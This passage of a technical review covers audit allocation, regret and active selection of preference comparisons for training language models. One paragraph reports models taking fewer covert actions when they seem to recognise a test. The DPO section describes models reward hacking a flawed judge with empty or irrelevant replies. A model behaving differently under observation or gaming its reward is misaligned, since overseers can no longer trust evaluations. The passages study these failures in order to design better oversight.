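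In this example, a clean check counts as a loss of 1, a caught fault counts as 0, and η = 0.01. All three categories start at 33.3 percent. A clean check of code adds 1 ÷ 0.333 = 3 to code's loss, which lowers its probability to 32.7 percent and raises the other two to 33.7 percent. Because one result barely changes the policy, an opponent has to influence many results to steer it. Regret is on the order of √(KT ln K) for K options over T rounds, or about 115 for three categories and 4,000 checks, ignoring constants.

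### What low regret leaves out

That guarantee is weaker than it sounds if the opponent reacts to the policy. Regret compares the learner's performance with that of the best fixed choice against the moves the opponent actually made, but a different choice would have led to different moves.

In the speeding game, a learner with low regret ends up always choosing low inspection, as Blocki and colleagues point out. Drivers then speed, and the police get 0.2 a day. The regret is zero because high inspection would have earned only 0.19 against drivers who speed every day, but a public commitment would have earned 0.94. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) says of an algorithm in a similar position that it "certainly isn't learning how to choose good actions".

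A better measure is *policy regret*, which compares the learner with what a fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that policy all along. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) both treat it as more meaningful when opponents adapt. It is also much harder to keep low. The 2012 paper proves that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, an opponent with unlimited memory might base all its later behaviour on the first check, which the learner cannot undo.

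If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can repeat each choice for a block of rounds longer than that memory, so that the opponent's reaction settles, and judge the choice by the whole block. This gives policy regret of order T^(2/3), the same rate as when observing each result adds to the learner's loss.

Blocki and colleagues study opponents who come and go, such as tourists visiting for a week or temporary hospital staff. In their example, the police inspect heavily on the first day of each week and lightly on the other six. One tourist obeys on the first day and another speeds, but both obey for the rest of the week because they have seen heavy inspection. The police get an average payoff of 0.96 against the tourist who always obeys and 0.88 against the one who speeds on the first day. A learning algorithm can find such a schedule without knowing what drivers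 want, but in general no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Against an opponent who stays for the whole game and remembers everything, no algorithm, however slow, can guarantee low regret of this kind.

Learning is easier if everyone responds to the policy now in force and nobody plans ahead. The online learner of Das and colleagues announces a policy each round, and the agents respond in the way that is worst for the auditor. The mix of agents can change arbitrarily from round to round. The learner runs EXP3 over the roughly m² candidate policies, and with n agents its regret is of the order of

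n · √(T · m² · ln m)

Quadrupling the number of rounds therefore halves the average regret per round. This regret accounts for how the agents would have responded to each alternative policy, so the speeding problem does not arise. But the result holds only if the learner knows the payments and penalties and the agents do not give up anything in one round to mislead it in later ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study a learner that does not know how strong the temptations are. For one way of cheating, they find regret of order √T when temptations vary smoothly across the population, with fewer people at the higher levels, and of order T^(2/3) when temptations cluster at particular values. They too note that people who return round after round could hold back from cheating to mislead the learner.

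### What carries over to AI systems

Much of this theory applies directly to the people around an AI system, since contractors can lose contracts, users can lose accounts, and developers have reputations to protect and legal duties to meet. Field experiments on tax audits and other inspections provide evidence of how people respond in practice.

For a model in training, the penalty is a lower reward. Agarwal and colleagues are careful about the word "incentive", and use it only when the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. In their model an output gets the full reward unless an audit finds it bad. Let Ω be whatever training already pays for misbehaving, such as the extra approval for a persuasive wrong answer, and D the reward that a caught output loses. Training pushes against misbehaviour when

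p · D > Ω

This is the same deterrence condition as before. With Ω = 1 and D = 4, the audit rate must exceed 25 percent. If the developer audits 40 percent of code and 10 percent of summaries, training will discourage bad code and encourage bad summaries. This can happen without any intent or awareness of audits in the model, since optimisation can exploit gaps in auditing much as it can exploit a weak judge. Keeping the audit rates secret doesn't help, because the updates depend on how often bad work is penalised.

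The large penalties that make rare audits sufficient are also less practical in training. At an audit rate of 0.4 percent, about one bad output in 250 is penalized, and the rest are rewarded in full. The average reward may be right, but the signal is very noisy, and developers often rescale or cap extreme rewards to keep training stable.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their approach on a coding model with 7 billion parameters. One copy wrote a program or declined to answer, and a second copy tried to write a test that the program would fail. During training, Thompson sampling chose among eight sets of rewards for the pair. The share of attempts that ended in a wrong program fell from 62 to 29 percent, while it stayed at about 60 percent under three comparison methods. On a separate benchmark the share was 57 percent, compared with 84 percent under a fixed reward for correct answers. Part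 of the improvement came from the model declining more often, and on that benchmark it solved fewer problems than under the fixed reward. Each method had only one training run. The bandit chose rewards rather than outputs to audit, so the experiment supports adjusting incentives during training more than it supports any particular rule for allocating checks.

After release, the analogy is weaker. A check of a deployed model's output affects the model only if the developer responds by retraining, restricting or withdrawing it. It is uncertain whether a model treats any of these as a loss, and this may differ between models. If a model doesn't, D is zero and no audit rate will deter it. Checks can still catch bad outputs and supply data for the next round of training, but the company should not count on deterrence when it sets the budget.

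Predictable audits are a problem even when the audited party has no stake in the result. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they appeared to recognise a test. A staged test can therefore make a system look safer than it is in ordinary use. Reviewers can avoid this problem by randomly sampling real outputs after the model has produced them, because nothing distinguishes the outputs they will read while the model is writing.

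## Experiments in which active choice of comparisons saves labels

In preference training, nobody benefits from avoiding a check. Researchers can train one model on actively chosen comparisons and another on random ones, then count how many labels each needs to reach the same quality. Several such experiments have found that active choice greatly reduces the number of labels needed, though most used software instead of human raters.

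### Early experiments, 2017 to 2024

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons collected so far. To choose the next comparisons, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each reward model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

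Christiano and colleagues tested this rule against choosing pairs at random, using 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. A program supplied the labels by always preferring the clip with the higher true score. The results were mixed, and they reported that the rule, which they called a crude approximation, made performance worse on some tasks.

The timing of the comparisons mattered more. If they all came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

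*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) applied active selection to mathematical solutions written by a language model. Human labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and a reward model learned to predict the marks. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. The labellers mostly saw "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which had high scores but reached the wrong final answer. For example, a ten-step solution with a probability of 0.99 for every step scores 0.90. If its final answer is wrong, the reward model must be mistaken about at least one step, and the labeller can find out which. This selection method needs an answer key, and most outputs that people have to review don't have one.

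Lightman and colleagues measured the saving on smaller models, with their largest reward model as the labeller, because the full dataset has 800,000 step labels and collecting a second one at random would have been too expensive. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Four-fifths of the solutions they chose for labelling were the wrong ones that the selector found most convincing, and the rest were the most convincing of the remaining solutions, right or wrong. They plotted performance against the number of solutions labelled and fitted one line for active selection and one for uniform selection. From the slopes, they estimated that active selection was about 2.6 times as efficient.

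The largest active dataset, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below its trend line. Lightman and colleagues think this was because 200 is a large part of a pool of 1,000, which limits how varied the selection can be. They also tried retraining the selector as new labels came in, but the process was unstable and the final models were no better. The selection also overrepresented wrong solutions so much that they did not think the dataset was suitable on its own for training a reward model that judges only final answers.

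Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four ways of choosing two responses to show a rater. Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote the responses. The passive method used two random responses, while the other three methods picked from 100 candidates. Boltzmann exploration favoured responses with high predicted rewards. Infomax used an ensemble of ten reward models and chose the pair whose predicted outcome varied most between them. Double Thompson sampling drew one of the ten models at random and took the response it scored highest, then drew again until it had a different response. If six of the ten models score response A highest, three score B highest and one scores C highest, double Thompson sampling will compare A with B about 71 percent of the time. It will never select a response that none of the ten scores highest.

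Double Thompson sampling, which shares the aim of bandit methods, did best. It matched the passive method's performance at 30,000 labels with about a tenth as many. Infomax, which shares the aim of active learning, did very well early on but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept collecting information about responses already known to be poor.

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) tested active selection of comparisons with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. One acquisition rule chose prompts for which the model's responses varied most, another chose pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward, and a third combined the two. GPT-4 acted as the rater. The models had about 800 million parameters, and each result is an average over nine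 runs.

The rule based on the predicted difference usually did better than random choice. When the task was to complete a movie review positively, 256 labels chosen by this rule gave a win rate of 82 percent against the original model, compared with 76 percent for random choice. With 768 labels, the gap narrowed to 90 percent versus 88 percent. On summaries of Reddit posts, 512 labels chosen by the rule gave a win rate of 60 percent against human-written summaries, compared with 56 percent for random choice. Choosing prompts by the variety of responses alone did little better than random choice.

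Labeling pairs on which the model is already confident can help because DPO gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, even though a comparison is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. If the model gives the winning response a 5 percent chance of being preferred, DPO gives the example a weight of 0.95. If the model gives it a 95 percent chance, the weight is only 0.05. A near-tie gets about 0.5 whichever response wins. Confident pairs are therefore useful when the model is often confidently wrong, and Muldrew and colleagues found that their rule selected many such pairs. This advantage should shrink as the model gets better at predicting preferences. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) retests a similar rule on more modern models.

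Another weakness of uncertainty rules is that they can choose many similar items. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found this in preference data and added a term that favours a varied set of prompts. The combined rule needed 33 to 68 percent fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences. People had supplied those labels beforehand, so the experiment used real human judgements but did not test the effect of asking people about the chosen pairs.

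### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In their 2024 experiments, Dwaracherla and colleagues updated the reward model but kept the language model that wrote the responses fixed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated both models as the labels came in. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science.

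For each prompt, the current model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small reward networks predicts the outcome of every pair, and the rater sees the pair whose predictions have the greatest variance. Like BALD, this rule does not select a pair if every network predicts that the two responses are equally likely to be preferred.

In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between these would reveal almost nothing about what makes an answer correct. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

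#### Keeping the ensemble from agreeing too soon

An ensemble is useful for this only if its members disagree about unfamiliar responses. Networks trained on the same labels can end up making similar predictions even where they have no data. Asghari and colleagues prevent this with *randomised prior networks*. Each member adds the outputs of two networks, one with random weights that never change and one that learns from the labels.

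Suppose that for one kind of response, one member's fixed network gives +0.8 and another's gives −0.6. If the total should be 0.3 according to the labels, the first member's trainable network learns to add −0.5 and the second's learns to add +0.9, so the two members agree. For a kind of response with no labels, the trainable networks have not learned this correction, so the random differences remain and the variance stays high. All the members share the main body of the reward model, so they increase the number of parameters by well under 5 percent.

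#### Updating after every batch

After every 64 choices, the algorithm updates the reward model and then the language model. The reward model scores responses to another 64 prompts that no rater has seen, and the language model trains on those scores as well.

The training signal for a response is its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus one half. If response A has a 70 percent chance of beating response B, A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2. Training then makes the model more likely to produce A and less likely to produce B. In earlier online methods, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. Returning to an earlier version of the model or training more slowly avoided the collapse but reduced performance.

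Asghari and colleagues solved the problem by adding a small positive number, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to every signal. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, A would get +0.25 and B −0.15. A plausible explanation is that when B becomes less likely, some of the lost probability may go to responses that are worse than B. The nudge would limit this by making the model slightly more likely overall to produce the responses it has already tried.

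### How much comes from choosing the pairs

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method performed as well as standard offline training did with 200,000. But the two methods differ in more than how they choose pairs. Asghari and colleagues compared four versions, which makes it possible to separate the effects of these differences.

| Version | Source of responses | When the models are updated | Pair shown to the rater |
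| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Starting model | After all labels are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | Current model | Every 64 labels | Two of 16, at random |
| Information-directed | Current model | Every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the greatest variance |

Comparing offline with online training shows the effect of fresh responses and frequent updates, including the nudge. The effect of choosing the pair is the difference between online and information-directed training. The information-directed version also uses a slightly more complex network for its main reward estimate, but Asghari and colleagues found that this did not help the other versions.

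Both steps improved the win rate, and Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as very large. However, they report the tenfold saving in labels only for the two steps together, so the saving from choosing pairs alone must be less than tenfold. A developer who already retrains periodically should also expect a smaller gain, since periodic training did much better than the offline version. The 2017 Pong result also suggests that a reward model needs labels on what the system does now, however the developer chooses among them.

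The variance rule's success is surprising because it is essentially the infomax rule that fell behind in 2024. The online updates may explain the difference. In 2024 the 100 candidates always came from the same model, so infomax could keep selecting poor responses for comparison. In 2026 the language model became less likely to write poor responses as it learned, and the most informative pair more often contained two good ones. Comparing the variance rule directly with double Thompson sampling in the online setting would test this explanation.

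### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. They then extended both curves. The offline curve has to extend from 200,000 labels to a billion, which is 5,000 times further than the data.

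The projection is very sensitive to the fitted constants. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match the new method grows as a power of the number the new method uses. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold saving at a million requires an exponent of about 2.2. With an exponent of 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold, and with an exponent of 1 it would stay at tenfold.

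The formula also assumes that both methods keep improving towards a win rate of 100 percent. In the 2024 experiments, every method's performance appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. If the new method levels off before a million labels, the projected saving will be too high.

All the choices in the experiment came from a reward model rather than from people. Google had trained this reward model on real human feedback and based it on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the one being trained in the experiment. The same reward model then scored the results, so if it has a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, a method that learns this bias quickly will appear more efficient.

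### Labelling only what is undecided

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, treat the choice of pairs as a problem in experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing which measurements to take. Given a fixed set of pairs, they aim to predict the preferred response in each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means finding the sign of each pair's *margin*, the difference between the two responses' scores.

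Standard designs reduce uncertainty about the margins regardless of how large the margins are. Suppose the margin of pair 1 is between 0.5 and 2.5, and that of pair 2 is between −0.3 and 0.5. A standard design selects pair 1 for labeling because its interval is wider. But that whole interval is above zero, so we already know the first response is better. Zhao and Jun's method selects pair 2, where the better response is still unknown because the interval includes zero.

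They express this in a single objective. Let z be the difference between the features of a pair's two responses, θ the true weights of those features, and λ the share of labels that goes to each pair. The matrix H measures how much information those labels provide about the weights. The best allocation is the one that achieves

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs z of (zᵀ H⁻¹ z) / (zᵀθ)²

The numerator is the uncertainty about a pair's margin, and the denominator is the square of that margin. Common designs leave out the denominator. Including it directs more labels to pairs with small margins, or to other pairs that provide information about the same features.

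#### The guarantee and its price

The true weights are unknown, so the algorithm starts with a batch of labels spread widely over the features. It then works in rounds, estimating the weights, calculating a new allocation and setting aside the pairs whose outcome seems settled. Zhao and Jun prove that, with high probability, it predicts every pair correctly after a number of labels that depends mainly on ρ*, ignoring logarithmic factors and some other terms. The guarantee is *instance-dependent*, meaning that the bound on the number of labels is lower for easier sets of pairs. Earlier guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case.

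They also prove a lower limit that applies to any reliable method. If no response has more than an 88 percent chance of beating its rival, ρ* is at most 1.2 times the matching quantity in the lower limit. If some have a 99.3 percent chance, ρ* can be up to 19 times that quantity.

The proof of the guarantee requires a sample that does not depend on earlier results, for much the same reason that adaptive sampling biases recorded error rates. After the last round, the algorithm therefore collects new labels for every pair it asked about in the main rounds and uses only these labels for the final reward model. This doubles the number of labels the main phase requires.

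#### A simpler rule

Zhao and Jun's second method avoids this cost, though it lacks the general guarantee. At each step it asks about the pair with the largest

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated margin|

The score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for pair 1 above and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for pair 2. A negative score means the interval excludes zero, so the pair is settled.

They show the advantage on a problem with d unrelated pairs, where all but one have a margin of 1 and the last has a small margin ε. A standard design samples all the pairs almost equally until the hardest one is settled, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The new rule stops sampling each easy pair once it is settled, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

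Real pairs share features, so the gain is likely to be smaller. Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear reward model on top of it, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 runs. The rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random choice. A standard design did well early but improved slowly, while plain uncertainty sampling started slowly and later caught up. Zhao and Jun report accuracy at each number of labels but do not calculate a percentage saving.

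They also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two other reward models judged the picks. The new rule did better in every comparison, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In a separate test, they ran the full design method on 100 artificial pairs, 40 of them difficult. It settled more pairs than any alternative after about 10,000 labels and again after 20,000. Plain uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept selecting the difficult pairs, which all gave information about nearly the same thing.

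Trying to predict every pair correctly can waste labels. If 51 percent of people prefer the first response, it takes about 2,500 labels before that response's lead is as large as one standard error. If 70 percent prefer it, about five labels are enough. Yet choosing the wrong response in the 51 percent case would please 49 percent of people instead of 51. A developer who wants a good assistant might do better to leave such close pairs undecided. Zhao and Jun say the effect of their reward models on the final language model is still an open question.

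### Two smaller studies

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, adapted the Swiss tournament system from chess, in which each round matches players with similar scores. Their method pairs items to maximise p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first item wins, and stops when no informative pairs remain. They simulated 100 items with hidden scores and measured how closely each method's estimates matched those scores. Their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, so their method saved about 86 percent of the comparisons.

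This is probably too optimistic for language models. A hundred items have only 4,950 pairs, so the random method sampled the same pairs several times. The items also had no features, so a comparison gave no information about items outside the set. A reward model has to generalise to responses that nobody has compared, and a ranking of 100 fixed items does not test this.

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) trained one reward model instead of an ensemble, aiming to measure uncertainty with less computation. They used the curvature of the model's training loss to estimate how uncertain the weights in its final layer were. The more sharply the loss curves as a weight changes, the more closely the data determine that weight. Their acquisition rule picks a strong response and then a rival, and a setting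 controls whether the rival should be another strong response or one whose chance of being preferred is uncertain.

With 1,400 labels on a 70-million-parameter model, the best setting predicted 59.7 percent of preferences correctly, compared with 56.1 percent for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5 and 54.9 percent. The first result averages three runs, and the second comes from a single run. Both comparisons use the best of five settings, which favours the new method. The random version also scored lower with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, so at least some of the larger gap may be noise. The labels came from another reward model, and Cercola and colleagues call for tests with human raters.

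### What simulated raters cannot show

Simulated raters make these experiments affordable. Muldrew and colleagues ran each method nine times, with new responses each time, which would have been impractical with people. But unlike human raters, a simulator stays equally reliable over thousands of answers, and its labels cost the same for easy and difficult comparisons.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels from both people and a program, so their results give some idea of how the two compare. On the robot tasks, human labels were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, except on one task, where they did better because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. On the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did no better than 3,300 from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people made mistakes and that different contractors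 judged the same run inconsistently. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the agent's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues compared actively chosen pairs with random ones only on the program's labels, so their human results do not show whether active choice helped.

#### Disagreement

Some simulators include random variation. The one Dwaracherla and colleagues used gave the same answer about 62 percent of the time when given the same pair twice, as it would if one response in every pair had about a 75 percent chance of winning. They interpret the variation as differences between raters. The simulator agreed with about 75 percent of human choices in their test data.

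Random variation is a poor model of disagreement between people who want different things. If 60 percent of raters always prefer short answers and 40 percent always prefer detailed ones, a Bradley–Terry simulator will represent them as a single rater who prefers the short answer 60 percent of the time. With enough labels, a reward model will learn to score short answers slightly higher, though no rater has a slight preference for them. An acquisition rule may also keep selecting such pairs if the few raters who label them disagree. Liu and colleagues therefore treat choosing raters as part of the problem of choosing comparisons.

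*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) shows that results can change with human labels. In its main experiments, the labels came from a program that always preferred the behaviour with the higher total reward. In a further test with labels from a crowd of people, choosing comparisons actively did no better than choosing them at random, whichever method was used. None of the reward models fitted these labels well, possibly because people in the crowd had different preferences.

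#### Difficulty and fatigue

The most informative pairs may also be the hardest to judge. A rule that favours near-ties will give people two responses of similar quality, which they may have to read closely to tell apart. The convincing wrong solutions that Lightman and colleagues chose are a clearer case, since each contains an error that a reward model had already missed. Human labellers graded such solutions for the full dataset, but the 2.6-fold saving comes from the experiment in which a large reward model graded them.

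If people need 2.6 times as long to grade a convincing wrong solution as a random one, a 2.6-fold saving in labels saves no time. A tenfold saving in labels would be about a fourfold saving in time. Difficult pairs may also tire people sooner, and tired raters may make mistakes on the easy pairs too.

Labels quickly become less informative as the error rate rises. When both answers are equally likely, a label that is wrong 10 percent of the time provides about 0.53 bits of information, and one that is wrong 30 percent of the time provides about 0.12. If choosing harder pairs raised the error rate from 10 to 30 percent, people would need more than four times as many labels to get the same information.

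A developer could measure these effects by randomly assigning raters to actively chosen or random pairs and recording how long each judgement takes. Giving some pairs in both groups to a second rater would show whether the actively chosen ones produce more disagreement. The developer could then compare the models trained on each group's labels, per hour of human work as well as per label.

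## Experiments in which random choice does as well or better

Other recent experiments have found that active choice saves no labels, or that random pairs produce a better model. These experiments also used labels from software, so rater fatigue or inconsistency can't be why the results differ.

### Active choice in online training

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues tested active choice in online DPO. In this method, a model writes responses, a judge picks the better one in each pair, and the model trains directly on those picks before it writes the next batch. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters to be harmless, be helpful or follow general instructions. The judges were DeBERTa (a small reward model and the weakest judge), Beaver (a reward model specialised in safety), Skywork (a strong general reward model) and three sizes of GPT-5.

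The active rule follows the combined rule of Muldrew and colleagues. It keeps the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, and from those it takes the pairs with the largest difference in reward. The rule uses the reward that DPO implies for each response:

r = β · ln(current probability of the response / its probability before training)

where β is a constant. If training has doubled the probability of response A and halved that of response B, their rewards differ by 2β ln 2, or about 1.4β. Before the first update no probability has changed, so every difference is zero and this part of the rule can't tell the pairs apart. Later, the difference shows how far training has already separated the two responses, which may have little to do with how useful another label would be.

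The judge that had supplied the labels compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO. Random choice led to a higher average win rate than active choice in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. For example, when GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85 percent of comparisons after training on random pairs and 66 percent after training on actively chosen ones. When the full GPT-5 judged responses to general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B won 55 percent with random pairs and 49 percent with actively chosen ones, so the actively trained model was no better than it had been before DPO.

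Active choice also took about 20 times as long as random choice. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model lasted 181 seconds instead of 9, because the rule needs extra responses to choose from and has to score them. The rule did not consistently save human labels here. If it had, the delay would hardly have mattered, because three minutes of computing costs much less than an hour of a specialist's time.

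### High win rates and falling ability

Oh and colleagues also tracked accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, covering areas such as science and common sense. When DeBERTa judged harmlessness, they often found win rates above 90 percent together with drops of more than ten points in benchmark accuracy. The table gives averages over three runs for the harmlessness settings in which random pairs did the most damage.

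| Judge | Model | Win rate, random (%) | Win rate, active (%) | Benchmark change, random (points) | Benchmark change, active (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | 96.5 | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |

These averages include both collapsed and uncollapsed runs, so they do not show the win rate in a collapsed run. For Gemma-2B with Beaver, the standard deviation is 15.9 points, which fits one run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing.

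Gemma-2B is the clearest exception to the negative result, because active choice prevented its collapses under both judges. Active choice did not reliably prevent collapse elsewhere. When DeBERTa judged general instructions, Llama-3.2-3B lost an average of 9.4 points with active choice and gained 1.1 with random choice. When Skywork judged the same task, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than nine points with both active and random choice. Skywork is a strong reward model, so a better judge does not always prevent collapse either. The GPT-5 results show no such collapse, but the runs with Qwen2.5-7B also used one-fifth the learning rate, which may be part of the reason.

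In one Gemma-2B run under Beaver, the win rate rose while the replies got worse. Before training, the replies averaged 206 characters. After 200 steps, 10 of 16 sampled replies were empty, and after 500 steps all of them were. Beaver still gave the model a win rate above 70 percent. An empty reply can't cause harm, so a safety judge can presumably rate it above a long reply that might. Under DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B scored well with an irrelevant reply instead. When asked what naphthalene does, it replied that an election had not been rigged.

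Choosing pairs more cleverly cannot reliably fix this, because the flawed judge supplies every label. A rule that learned the judge's preferences faster might only lead the model to produce empty replies sooner. If a reward model supplies the training labels, some human checks are therefore better used outside the training loop, on a random sample of the trained model's current replies. In the Gemma-2B run, a person who read five random replies at step 200 would have had a 99 percent chance of seeing an empty one. A subtler flaw, such as a slight bias toward flattery, would take many more checks to find.

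*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) proposes sending pairs of replies to a stronger language model when the reward model's uncertainty is high, and using the stronger model's judgments immediately in training. Like other uncertainty rules, this misses confident mistakes. For example, if Beaver prefers an empty reply with high confidence, the pair is never sent to the stronger model.

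### Good answers and useful pairs

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026; presented at ICML) compared nine ways of choosing pairs and found that standard duelling-bandit rules did worse than random choice.

Thirty language models each wrote one response to each of about 60,000 prompts. The models came from 12 families and had between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, so the quality of the responses varied widely. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicted each response's score and how uncertain that score was, and most of the active rules used these predictions to choose two responses per prompt. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters then rated both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the response with the higher average became the preferred one. The researchers retrained the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

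They used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows the average gap between the judge's ratings of the two responses, followed by the gains over the starting model. The DPO column averages the gains on four benchmarks of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, on which the starting model averaged 0.506 out of 1. The last column shows the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, where the starting score was 0.290.

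| Method | Pair chosen | Quality gap | Gain after DPO | Gain as reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any two responses | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses and one of the other three | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, after the judge has rated them all | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model's responses, with no judge | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
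| InfoMax | The two whose outcome is most uncertain | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses likely to be the best | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest choice for best and its closest rival | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | One likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The two with the largest plausible gap | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

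InfoMax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from earlier work on duelling bandits. After DPO, they gained 0.016 to 0.023, at most half as much as random pairs. The two new rules gained more than twice as much as random pairs.

Melikidze and colleagues designed both new rules to look for large differences in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws a plausible score for every response and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB has no random element. It takes the pair with the highest value of

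1 / (1 + e^−(upper bound for A − lower bound for B))

which is the most optimistic estimate of the chance that A beats B. Suppose three responses have predicted scores of 2.0 ± 0.3, 1.9 ± 0.3 and −1.0 ± 1.0. For the first against the second, the difference between the bounds is 2.3 − 1.6 = 0.7, which gives 67 percent. For the first against the third it is 2.3 + 2.0 = 4.3, which gives 99 percent, so DeltaUCB compares those two. Double Thompson sampling would nearly always compare the first with the second.

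#### Why low regret makes poor training pairs

A duelling bandit achieves low regret by showing people good responses. A selection rule like double Thompson sampling therefore pairs excellent responses with each other as it learns, and the average gap between the two responses in a pair falls to 0.27 points on a five-point scale.

DPO then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. If the other response is almost as good, the model learns little about what to avoid, and the judge is more likely to have preferred the wrong one. A poor response is more useful for this comparison, and nobody has to rely on it as an answer.

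Changing which models wrote the responses partly tested this explanation. Double reversed Thompson sampling gained 0.112 with all 30 models but only 0.017 with the 15 largest, less than random pairs had gained with all 30. It gained 0.073 with the 15 smallest and 0.090 with a mixture of the five largest and five smallest. Rules that choose pairs with wide gaps therefore need a pool that contains some bad answers. Gap size alone doesn't determine the gain, however, since MaxMin produced the widest gaps but gained less than DeltaQwen, whose gaps were half as wide.

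#### A different order for reward models

The same pairs can differ greatly in value between DPO and reward model training. DeltaQwen had the highest gain after DPO but by far the lowest for reward models. InfoMax tied for last after DPO but scored 0.019 above random for reward models, just below the 0.02 difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant.

A reward model has to rank all kinds of responses, but DeltaQwen gives it only the output of two Qwen models. Zhao and Jun make the related point that regret-like measures don't penalize a reward model that correctly identifies the best of three responses but puts the other two in the wrong order.

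The new rules' benefit to reward models is also uncertain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs in the table. But DeltaUCB beat random pairs by 0.023 to 0.061 on all four collections of prompts they tried. The new rules have a much clearer advantage after DPO, where their five-seed averages were 0.114 and 0.101. On the three other collections, they gained 0.088 to 0.114, compared with 0.033 to 0.052 for random pairs and 0.008 to 0.020 for the duelling rules.

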